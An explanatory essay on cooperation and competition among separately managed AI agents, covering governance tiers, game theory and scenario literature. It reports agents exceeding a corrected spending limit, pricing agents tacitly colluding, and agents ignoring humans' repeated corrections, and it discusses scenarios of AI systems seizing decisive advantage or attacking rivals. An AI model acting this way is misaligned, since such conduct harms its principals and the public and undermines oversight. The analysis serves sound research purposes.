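# When separately managed AI systems cooperate or compete for resources, and why the outcome is hard to predict

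## One system in many parts, and many systems under separate managers

AI systems increasingly act for particular people and organisations. They book travel, write code, set prices and bid in auctions, using budgets, networks, calendars and markets that other such systems also use. If one manager runs all the systems toward one goal, dividing the work and resources among them is an engineering problem. When different managers run them for different ends, each system's results also depend on choices its manager doesn't control, and the systems may share resources, interfere with one another or compete. Researchers have studied both arrangements for about four decades. The same software can be used in either, so the first step is to tell them apart.

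In a hospital ward, heart monitors from one maker, infusion pumps from another and ventilators from a third may all send their readings by radio. Other wireless equipment nearby can cause such a device to lose data, according to *Wireless Medical Devices*, guidance from the US medical regulator, the FDA. Telemetry devices from different manufacturers often use proprietary protocols and cannot coexist in the same frequency band, according to *Radio/Network Choices, Options, and Coexistence* from AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical equipment. Ordinary Wi-Fi networks coexist more easily, but at 2.4 gigahertz they have only three channels that do not overlap, so someone has to plan which channels two makers' networks will use in the same corridor.

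*A Review of Protocol Implementations and Energy Efficient Cross-Layer Design* describes the two basic ways to share a channel. Under contention, each device listens, transmits if the channel is free, and otherwise waits before trying again. Under scheduling, each device has its own time slots, which prevents collisions but requires all the devices to stay synchronised, and this can become a burden in a large network. *Variable Scheduling to Mitigate Channel Losses in Energy-Efficient Body Area Networks* models scheduling for one patient who wears *n* sensors. A hub divides time into rounds of *n* slots and gives each sensor one slot of its own in each round. A single hub covering the whole ward would end the competition for airtime, provided that three manufacturers let it schedule their devices.

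Some arrangements fall in between. In one scheme from *Interference Mitigation Schemes for Wireless Body Area Sensor Networks*, each patient's network keeps its own coordinator, but coordinators within range exchange schedules. When two slots clash, the one with lower priority waits. This works because all the coordinators use the same priority ranking.

Systems on a hospital ward can fail even when they aren't competing for resources. *Challenges With Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring and Wireless Clinician Notification Systems* reviews a trial of blood-oxygen monitors used after surgery. The hospital had just upgraded its wireless network, and the monitors' maker had installed firmware to match. When a monitor lost its connection, it had to authenticate again, which the firmware supported poorly, and the nurses' central station stopped showing readings. The hospital managed the network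 and the maker managed the monitors, but nobody was responsible for making sure the two worked together.

### The terms, and an old distinction

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A pump that waits for a free channel is a borderline case. The agents discussed here are mostly software built on a large language model, and they run in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats that loop as what makes a system an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledges that the line is not always clear. An agent's *principal* is the person, group or other body it acts for.

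A *shared resource* is anything that several agents use and can exhaust or overload, such as airtime, computing power, money or appointment slots. A *single distributed agent* is one system whose parts run in many places but serve one goal under one manager. A *multiagent setting* contains several agents that have different managers or different goals, and whose results depend on each other's actions. Many writers use "multi-agent system" more loosely for any group of agents that affect one another, including teams that work for a single owner.

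The distinction is much older than language models. *Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 1997) surveyed a field then known as distributed artificial intelligence, which traditionally had two branches. Distributed problem solving split one large problem among different processors and combined their solutions, and its difficulties were in managing information. In research on multiagent systems, the pieces could go to separate problem solvers "with their own interests and goals".

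Stone and Veloso argued that some domains require separate systems. If company X makes tires and buys its lug nuts from company Y, a single system to automate production would have to model the internal workings of both companies, and neither is likely to give the other's designer that information or control. They also cited a case study of hospital scheduling, in which nurses wanted to shorten patients' stays while X-ray operators wanted to keep their machines in use. Each group needed its own agent because the two judged schedules by different criteria.

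They distinguished one agent from several by control, not hardware. Several robots that send everything they sense to one central process, and take their actions from it, are one agent with several bodies. Four robots that each decide for themselves are four agents, even if all of them are chasing the same prey. Such a team has one goal but no central decision, so it falls between the two definitions above, which suggests that a single criterion will not sort every case.

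### Four tests

1. Whose goal do the parts serve? Similar goals are not enough. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents after the same prize, which only one can win, have symmetric objectives. Only teammates who win or lose together have identical ones.
2. Who can overrule the parts? The hub can make a sensor wait. The pump maker cannot silence another firm's ventilator; it can only ask.
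3. What information do the parts pool? A central process sees everything that its parts see. Separate agents know what the others reveal, and a self-interested party often has reason to reveal little.
4. Who bears the cost of overuse? If one budget pays for everything, its manager feels every waste. If a pump floods the channel and the heart monitors lose data, the cost lands on someone else.

The goal test and the cost test show whether an agent has any reason to take more than its share, and the overruling test shows whether anyone can stop it. Agents that share a goal can often fill gaps in their pooled information by talking, but agents with opposed goals may not believe what they hear.

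### Borderline cases

Current coding tools often run worker agents in parallel on parts of a job, under an orchestrating agent that assigns the work. There is one user, one goal and one bill, and the orchestrator can stop a worker. By three of the tests, this is a single distributed agent. It fits the information test less well, because each running instance has its own context and learns of the others' work only through what they pass on or leave behind.

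That gap alone can disrupt a group's work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the study by Reid and colleagues, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system and none had anything to gain from confusion. One agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted. They devoted all their efforts to recovering it, even as humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

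The classification changes if the owner gives each agent its own task but has them all share one budget. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents one pool of API credits (prepaid use of a software service), refilled daily. An agent pursuing its own task does best by spending freely, so the pool runs out well before the refill and every agent stalls, including those that used little. The agents still have one owner, who could impose quotas the next morning. Until then, the goal test and the cost test give much the same results as they would for separately managed agents.

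Copies of one model that serve different users are separate systems, even though they can look like a single system running in many places. AI software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of running instances. Suppose two of those instances are each told to book a table for two at eight, and only one table is left. They have identical software and identically worded goals, but only one can get the table for its users. The company that hosts the model could in principle overrule both instances, but it has no mandate to decide which couple matters more.

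Stone and Veloso had already made room for this. Agents with identical goals, knowledge and decision procedures still count as several if they receive different inputs and make their own decisions. Sameness can even make sharing harder. The survey reports work by Roychowdhury and colleagues on identical agents that share a set of identical resources and cannot communicate. If every agent sees the current use of all the resources, all of them move at once to the least used one. If each sees only part of the picture, they spread out. (What separate management costs is something that experimenters can measure, by serving the same users first with one agent for everyone and then with one agent each.)

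An agent that knows its counterpart runs the same software might still hold back, reasoning that the two will probably choose alike and so the other will hold back too. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which Hammond and colleagues list among the possible routes to cooperation between similar agents. It may well help copies avoid an arms race, but it does not give them a common goal. It also doesn't help when both want the last table in the restaurant, because the table stays empty if both hold back.

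In the reverse case, one firm runs different models. It may combine models from several makers in one claims-handling pipeline, and Reid and colleagues suggest such mixing as a safeguard, since agents with a common base model tend to share blind spots. The pipeline is still a single distributed agent if one department sets the goal, reads the logs and pays the bills, because the different models then serve the same interest. This holds even if an outside vendor hosts a model, in which case the firm and the vendor jointly deploy one agent.

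It does matter whether the firm really acts as one manager. Reid and colleagues stretch the word "organisation" to cover a division or even a team, because their interests can diverge. The nurses and X-ray operators of the 1990s, for example, worked in the same hospital. If sales and finance each run an agent on a shared computing budget, and neither department is accountable for overspending, the company contains a multiagent setting.

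### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. When put in the same traffic scenes, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the fine-tuning. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules and used models far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't predict how often real systems would block an emergency vehicle. It does show that agents can each be good at following their own rule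 and still fail to coordinate because their rules differ.

They use *conflict* to mean any outcome, hostile or not, among agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Their example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Once the user has chosen, the other tables are of no use to that user. If they stay reserved while other people go without, the outcome is a conflict, even though every assistant did what its user asked.

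*Collusion* is cooperation that the agents' principals or the wider public did not want. The shared resource can be customers' money. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical online marketplace that forbids price-fixing, where several sellers each tell a pricing agent to maximise margin. After many price changes, each agent learns that rivals match price cuts, which leaves all the sellers with less, and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, even though the agents exchanged no messages and no seller asked for this result.

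Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not predict the same for conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and agents that pursue those goals more capably may make the outcome worse. Making each agent faithful to its principal does not solve these problems either, because agents that faithfully serve people with conflicting interests will also come into conflict.

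### When nobody controls the whole

The study by Reid and colleagues, prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government and published on 10 August 2026, builds a framework on the overruling test. It sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What can stop overuse of a shared resource |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation caps or halts its own agents |
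| Federated governance | Several organisations, under a common agreement or a platform's terms | Quotas, prices or automatic throttling across all participants |
| Open environment | No central body; some participants adopt voluntary standards | Each organisation can limit only its own agents |

In one of their illustrations, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. If the buyer and seller were departments of one firm, a manager could cancel the order, but between firms the deal is a commitment, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

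The same boundary also limits what each organisation can see. Neither can inspect the other's agent, and each one's logs cover only its own systems. Even a field labelled "deadline" may mean different things to sender and receiver. An error can therefore start in one organisation and cause damage in the other without either seeing the whole path.

Separate management also makes restraint harder. Reid and colleagues argue from incentives that an organisation which tells its agents to limit their use of a shared resource will quickly lose out to others that do not, so limits have to come from the common framework. They also cite classical research on commons, which found that shared resources can last when use is monitored, quotas are enforceable and sanctions increase gradually.

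In an open environment, even the goal test may not give an answer. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. An agent that meets a hundred others there cannot tell whether they represent a hundred separate interests or one. Reid and colleagues also consider the possibility that large populations of agents might acquire abilities or goals that no member has. Some scenario writers extend this idea to many narrow systems forming a single general one.

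Much of this framework describes arrangements that are not yet common. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Several of their cross-company examples still have people on one side, such as Walmart's negotiating agents, which deal with human suppliers. But a company can lose sole control of a system without notice. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now contains a part that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn of this, but the warning fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that an organisation enters a tier by its own decision to deploy there, since here the customer made the decision.

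## What scenario writers expect of a world with many AI systems

Writers were arguing about how a world with many AI systems would turn out long before companies began to connect their agents to one another. Most of them had in mind systems far stronger than an assistant that books restaurant tables, up to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. Their arguments still depend on factors that affect weaker systems too, such as how quickly a rival catches up and how much specialisation saves.

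### One system pulls ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a leading AI project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The project could then form a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, summarises Bostrom's reasons why an AI system could expand and seize control more easily than humans could. Human organisations lose efficiency as they grow, partly because their members pursue private interests. The parts of an AI system can all have the same goal, so the system can expand without that loss. They also have no motive to leak its secrets, and a rival that learned of a better method would need time to switch to it. The doubts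 and coordination problems that have discouraged human powers from seizing control would restrain an AI less.

Bostrom also gave an example in which a project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After the first nine months it reaches a crossover point, beyond which the AI mostly drives its own improvement. If the leader starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, it finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover point.

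Wu objects that a breakthrough does not by itself give control. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in 1945, but it did not rule the world even while it was the only country with the bomb. Rivals need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate.

Takahashi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. To dominate its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do, and the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each further step ahead multiplies the possibilities by ten, an agent with ten times its rival's computing power can predict only one step further. On this view, a modest lead in computing power gives an agent little advantage, and only a lead of many orders of magnitude would be safe.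 The objection is weaker where one unexpected move can settle the contest, as when an attacker finds a software flaw that the defender has missed.

### Services that stay separate

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to take the form of many services rather than one growing mind. Companies already sold AI services such as translation and image recognition, and he expected such services to multiply until they covered practically every task, including developing new services. AI would still speed up its own progress, because research consists of tasks that services can take over one by one, but no system would have to rewrite itself.

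Drexler thought the services would stay narrow because developers who optimise a translation system for quality and cost will leave out abilities that don't help it translate. He also saw nothing that would force the services to merge. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and customers benefit from keeping the agents apart because they can ask one for a plan and a competing agent for criticism.

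But many buyers want more than a bounded service. An agent that its owner could tell to earn money, with hardly any supervision, would be worth a great deal, and separate services don't offer the same thing. Drexler granted that people could combine services into a unified agent, and that evolutionary pressure might produce powerful agents from lesser ones.

Events since 2019 have also weakened his argument from cost. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but the leading developers now sell general models that translate, write code and plan trips. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes a field organised around building a single model that is as powerful as possible. Specialisation may still be useful among the agents that companies build on these models and equip with different tools and permissions.

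### Competition that harms people without anyone intending it

Writers on the subject call a world with one dominant AI power *unipolar* and a world with several *multipolar*. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) asked what competition in a multipolar world would do to everyone else.

In his main story, companies adopt software that can do their managers' work, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case against the companies. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Production then gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

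Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, and humanity dies out each time. He calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process because it reaches the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up.

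In one scenario, three expanding networks of automated factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth into three sectors, but people die out anyway. Peace among AI systems therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the agreement will be safe.

The story's weak point is that it doesn't explain why the proceeds never reach the shareholders, if each company's AI really serves them and they need to eat. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest, but not who ends up with the goods, and an economy that productive could feed everyone at little cost.

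A defender of the story can answer that loyalty to shareholders erodes gradually. A board that makes its AI chief executive check in before big decisions will be slower than a rival board that doesn't, so each board drops the check-ins while wishing that all the others would keep them. The disaster is then a failure to bargain, which a rule binding on every company could prevent. In the version with automated banks, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. The ending depends on this assumption about governments.

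### Specialists that add up to something general

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect many specialised agents, but think that together these could amount to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, which pass each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool.

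Their reasoning is mostly economic. Few tasks justify the price of the best model, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market for specialised AI agents develops. Shared communication protocols let these agents find and use one another. The group could gain general capabilities quite suddenly, for example when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. People might not recognise this at once, because there would be no single system to test.

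Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. If one firm runs all four, however, they are a single distributed agent. The example shows that dividing the work is useful, but not that agents with different owners would manage to do it.

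The scenario writers expect trouble over shared resources in the harder case, a market where agents buy skills from strangers. An agent that fills a common database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for every other agent. They propose a fee that rises with redundancy, so adding text that is 95% redundant would be expensive.

They also concede that if agents remain costly to connect, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later, and that centralised AI systems may suffer less from inefficiency than centralised human organisations do, as Bostrom argued.

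Single models have meanwhile gained some of the abilities that the patchwork is supposed to provide by combining agents. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks of less than three hours. By late 2026, the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent that can do more alone has less need to hire others, although it could still hire specialists that charge less.

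Singer and Garzino Demo give a reason other than price to expect groups of AI systems. They argue that on hard problems a diverse group beats even the best individual, because its members search in different places and don't all settle on the first promising answer. For example, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid for decades, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters held to the bacterial explanation until decisive evidence for it appeared in 1984.

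The argument is based on human science and mathematical models of group search, with the assumption that everyone in the group is trying to answer the same question. But agents with different owners may have good reason to withhold their best findings.

### Where the paths divide

Takahashi, in a paper first published in Japanese in 2018, arranged the possible futures as branches of one tree.

| Scenario | What the world looks like | What leads to it |
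|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | AI never works without human instructions | Autonomy proves impossible or too expensive |
| Ecosystem | Many agents depend on one another, and society cannot switch them off | Technical limits stop every agent short of a decisive advantage |
| Multipolar | Several powers coexist | One agent could dominate, but treaties, politics or other agents prevent it |
| Singleton | One agent dominates | That agent gets past every limit |

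The branches depend on six constraints. The earliest branch concerns autonomy, and the upper-bound scenario is now much less plausible because agents already work for hours without instructions. The next is whether any agent can gain a decisive advantage, which Takahashi defines strictly as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. An agent would need to be able to improve its own design, and it would need enough energy, since the laws of thermodynamics set the minimum energy that ordinary computing requires. It would also need better hardware, which depends on physical experiments that can only be sped up so far.

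Even then, the agent would need far more predictive power than its rivals, and distance would limit how much of its computing it could use at once, even if it added more copies of itself. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. An agent spread across the planet can either wait for such signals and react slowly, or let its parts decide locally and then spend time bringing them back into agreement.

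Takahashi suggests that if domination is possible after all, the choice between a multipolar world and a singleton may depend on whether designers can limit the agents' tendency to acquire resources. He expects most autonomous agents to have this tendency, because more computing power and sensors improve their predictions, which helps with almost any goal.

Luck can also decide the outcome, because an agent that happens to gain a temporary lead may make it permanent before the others catch up. Takahashi calls this a "frozen accident". He does not estimate how likely any of this is, and says he aims to identify the branch points rather than predict the future.

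### How a short delay can decide a race

*The Polarity Problem* (2023), a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models a race between two power-seeking AI systems, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a *takeoff*, which lasts from the moment it comes into existence until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff takes time *T* for both, but the follower starts later by a lag *L*. After takeoff, the leader needs time *A* to carry out an attack, and the follower needs time *D* to put up a defence.

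Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at *T* + *A*, and the follower is protected from *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

If both systems grow at the same pace, the length of the takeoff doesn't affect which one wins. Only the timing of attack and defence matters in this model, because a finished defence always holds, however strong the attacker has become. This contradicts Bostrom's timetable, in which accelerating growth widens the leader's advantage.

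In an invented case, takeoff takes 100 days, an attack 30 days and a defence 20 days.

| Lag | Leader can attack | Follower is protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Day 130 | Day 129 | Both survive |
| 11 days | Day 130 | Day 131 | Leader disables follower |

A two-day difference in the lag determines whether the world has one such system or two. The change is this abrupt only because the case treats every duration as known exactly. If the lag, the attack time and the defence time instead vary independently around those values, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of three days, lengthening the expected lag from 9 to 11 days raises the leader's chance of winning from about 42% to 58%.

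The model predicts a near-certain outcome only when the gaps between its inputs are wide. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

In later versions of the model, the systems choose whether to attack. Three things then make it more likely that several of them survive. A system has a reason to hold back if it expects to lose trade or suffer retaliation after a failed attack. If it doesn't know whether it is ahead, it has more reason to defend itself. And the more rivals there are, the more an attacker must defeat.

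The systems in the model cannot strike deals, however, so the model largely assumes that they will fight and shows who would win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend ruling out deals by arguing that a leader could take a concession and attack anyway. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word.

### Would many systems be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many systems. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning that its values match humanity's, then humanity's chance of a good outcome with a single winner is also about 10%. In a large population, roughly a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and people might survive as members of a coalition, much as small states do. They acknowledge that people could still die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

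If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%, but it is practically certain that at least one is not. More systems therefore make people safer only if the aligned ones can protect people better than the misaligned ones can harm them. The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent, and ten copies of one model are closer to one independent system than to ten.

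*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, argues that critics have studied the dangers of many systems much more closely than those of one, which would be a single point of failure. The post also describes tools that could make a world of many systems safer. One is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. Another is a personal AI agent that finds partners and negotiates deals for its user. If such agents could read each other's code, each could check in advance that the other would keep its side of a bargain.

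These designs are useful, but they don't show that many systems will be safe in practice. seL4 works because a designer controls how all the components fit together, and an open market of agents has no such designer. Someone would have to persuade competing owners to adopt the same protections. The post describes its discussion of which future is more likely as highly speculative.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence. It describes the overall effect of merging Western projects as very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. A 2026 paper from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that the AI industry may in any case be harder for one or two actors to dominate. Both papers are about how many organisations develop AI. This differs from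 how many agents compete, because copies of a single model can also be rivals.

### The facts in dispute

Scenario arguments can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs. For example, companies could each act sensibly and still crowd people out, and a short delay could decide who dominates. But the probabilities in *The Polarity Problem* depend on the durations someone enters, and Critch's stories end alike because he wrote the same competitive pressure into each. Better estimates require evidence from real systems, and much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact.

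Bostrom and Drexler differ on whether separation itself uses more resources. Bostrom's argument assumes that one system with a single goal avoids waste that separate parties can't. Drexler expected separate specialists to use fewer resources.

Scenario writers differ on whether scarcity will bring conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect powerful rivals to attack unless a failed attack would do them serious harm, while Tomašev and colleagues hope that prices and fees can keep agents from overusing what they share. Game theory describes conditions under which even selfish agents do better by sharing, but we have to observe real agents to learn whether they meet those conditions.

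It is also unclear whether similar systems act alike, and whether it would help if they did. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one model would have fewer conflicting aims. But Stone and Veloso reported that identical agents can all rush to the same resource. Singer and Garzino Demo expect uniform groups to settle on wrong answers too early.

The last disagreement is about whether anyone can forecast the outcome. Critch thinks competitive pressure makes the general trend predictable even when the details are not. Takahashi expects an AI ecosystem to behave unpredictably once its agents, or the links between them, are complex enough, and there are theoretical reasons why fixed rules can lead to different results. Both could be right, because a forecaster might correctly predict that automated companies will displace the others but be unable to say which automated companies will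 survive.

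## Game theory: when sharing a scarce resource pays

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show when agents that pursue only their own goals still do better by sharing, which depends on the kind of encounter. *Les Systèmes Multi Agents* (Ferber, 1995), a French textbook, classifies encounters between agents by whether their goals are compatible and whether their resources and skills are sufficient. Goals are incompatible if achieving one rules out achieving the other. Resources are anything an action needs, including tools, money, energy, space and time. They are insufficient if agents need more than is available at the same time and place. Skills are insufficient if an agent cannot do its task alone.

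| Goals | Resources | Skills | Type of encounter | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Sufficient | Sufficient | Independence | People passing on a wide street |
| Compatible | Sufficient | Insufficient | Simple collaboration | Specialists pooling their knowledge |
| Compatible | Insufficient | Sufficient | Obstruction | Road and air traffic |
| Compatible | Insufficient | Insufficient | Coordinated collaboration | Making an industrial product |
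| Incompatible | Sufficient | Sufficient | Pure individual competition | A foot race |
| Incompatible | Sufficient | Insufficient | Pure collective competition | A relay race |
| Incompatible | Insufficient | Sufficient | Individual conflict over resources | Animals defending territory |
| Incompatible | Insufficient | Insufficient | Collective conflict over resources | War |

Agents that merely obstruct each other can take turns. If two programs need the same printer, both can print, one a little later than the other. Two assistants that want the last table at a restaurant have incompatible goals, but their goals would be compatible if a second table were free. Scarcity can therefore make goals incompatible, so the variables are less independent than the report's table suggests. The *capacity ratio* is a simple measure of scarcity. It is the number of agents a resource can serve at once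 divided by the number that want it. If two parties want one restaurant table, the ratio is 0.5.

Ferber called the scheme a first approximation. It leaves out whether agents meet repeatedly, whether one has authority over another and how well they can anticipate each other. The type of interaction can also change with the level of analysis, since a company's employees may collaborate overall but have many small rivalries. The rest of his book assumes that agents have compatible goals and want to help one another. Game theory is more useful for the lower half of the table.

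### Two systems on one server

Suppose systems A and B work for different owners and share a server. In each round, each system either restrains itself or grabs as much computing time as it can. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by grabbing whether B shares (5 instead of 3) or grabs (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both grab and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by sharing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Mutual grabbing is its only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

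This result also holds for more capable agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In single rounds, the models consistently chose the selfish action, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length first.

Repeating the game can change the result, because grabbing in one round may leave a system worse off in later rounds. Suppose each system restrains itself until the other grabs, then grabs in every later round, a strategy called *grim trigger*. Let δ be the weight a system gives the next round relative to the current one. If it cares equally about both rounds but the next may not happen, δ is the probability that it will.

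An agent that always restrains itself can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that grabs now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays at least as well if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a 90% chance of another round each time, restraint is worth 30 and grabbing 14. With a 25% chance, restraint is worth 4 and grabbing about 5.3. The more a system gains by grabbing alone, the likelier another round must be for restraint to be worthwhile. If grabbing alone yielded 9 instead of 5, that chance would have to be at least 75%.

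Above the threshold, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two systems that both always grab are also in equilibrium. The threat of punishment doesn't work if both systems know which round is the last. Grabbing in that round can't be punished later, so both will grab. Since both will grab in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

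The grim trigger is also too harsh when errors happen, since one delayed message that looks like a grab would end cooperation for good. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), a version of her Nobel lecture, the political economist Elinor Ostrom reports that she and her colleagues found no case of people using the grim trigger in their studies of how fishers, farmers and others share natural resources.

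A milder strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which begins with restraint and then copies the other side's last move. It did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But because it forgives, it punishes cheating less. An agent that grabs once, accepts one round of punishment and then returns to restraint gets 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ. Tit-for-tat can therefore sustain restraint only if δ is at least 2/3.

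### Short-lived agents and strangers

An agent that runs for one task and then shuts down has almost no future rounds to consider. It may still show restraint if the penalty falls on its principal, who will use the server again through other agents. Its restraint then depends on how long the principal expects to use the server and whether the principal has told the agent to take that into account.

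Changing partners also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose each round has a 95% chance of being followed by another, and A meets one of *m* possible partners at random each time. A partner that A has cheated can retaliate only when the two meet again. The weight on that next meeting is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05*m*), which is 0.95 with one partner, 0.66 with ten and 0.16 with a hundred. It falls to the grim trigger's threshold of 0.5 at 19 partners. If partners can't recognise A when they meet it again, they can't retaliate against it specifically.

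Reputation can replace personal memory. Agents that can see how a stranger treated others can refuse to cooperate with cheats, as long as everyone expects to play again with someone. Tewolde and colleagues explain that a simple record may not be enough, because punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, so some agents will leave it to others. To discourage this, the record also has to show whom an agent grabbed from and what that partner had done before. Otherwise, a justified punishment will look like cheating.

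In their experiments, repetition led to cooperation, but that cooperation deteriorated drastically when partners varied. Reputation also depends on identities that are hard to replace. On a network like Moltbook, a principal could discard an agent with a bad record.

### Why agents would pay to fight

The prisoner's dilemma explains why agents take too much, but not why they would spend resources on fighting when they could agree on a split. Fearon (1995) asked this about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know that a war will bring them losses, so both should prefer a settlement that resembles the likely outcome and avoids those losses. He argued that many accepted explanations fail because they leave out what prevents such a settlement. For instance, the absence of a world government means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it doesn't explain why they would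 choose to.

Suppose two systems want the same pool of computing credits, worth 100. They could fight by flooding the scheduler with requests until one gives up. The winner takes the whole pool, and each side spends 10 on the fight.

Suppose systems A and B can either split a pool of 100 units or fight for all of it, and each loses 10 units by fighting. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both. If both put their chance at 65%, each expects 65 − 10 = 55. Matching what both expect would take 110 units, so no split of the pool can do it.

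In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 120%. The extra 20 points are the total that fighting would waste. If a fight wasted only 2 for each side, the limit would be 104%, and two agents that each put their chance of winning at 53% would fight. So when fights waste less, it takes less overconfidence to start one.

Fearon argues that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak agent gets a better share if the other believes it is strong, so the two can't reliably correct their estimates by telling each other how strong they are. Trustworthy records of each side's computing budget would help, but an agent with hidden reserves may prefer not to reveal them.

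This makes individual conflicts hard to predict. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the credit dispute, an observer might know the size of the pool and the cost of fighting but not the two private estimates, and whether a deal exists depends on those estimates.

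Agents can also fight when they agree about their chances of winning. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would be better for both sides but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

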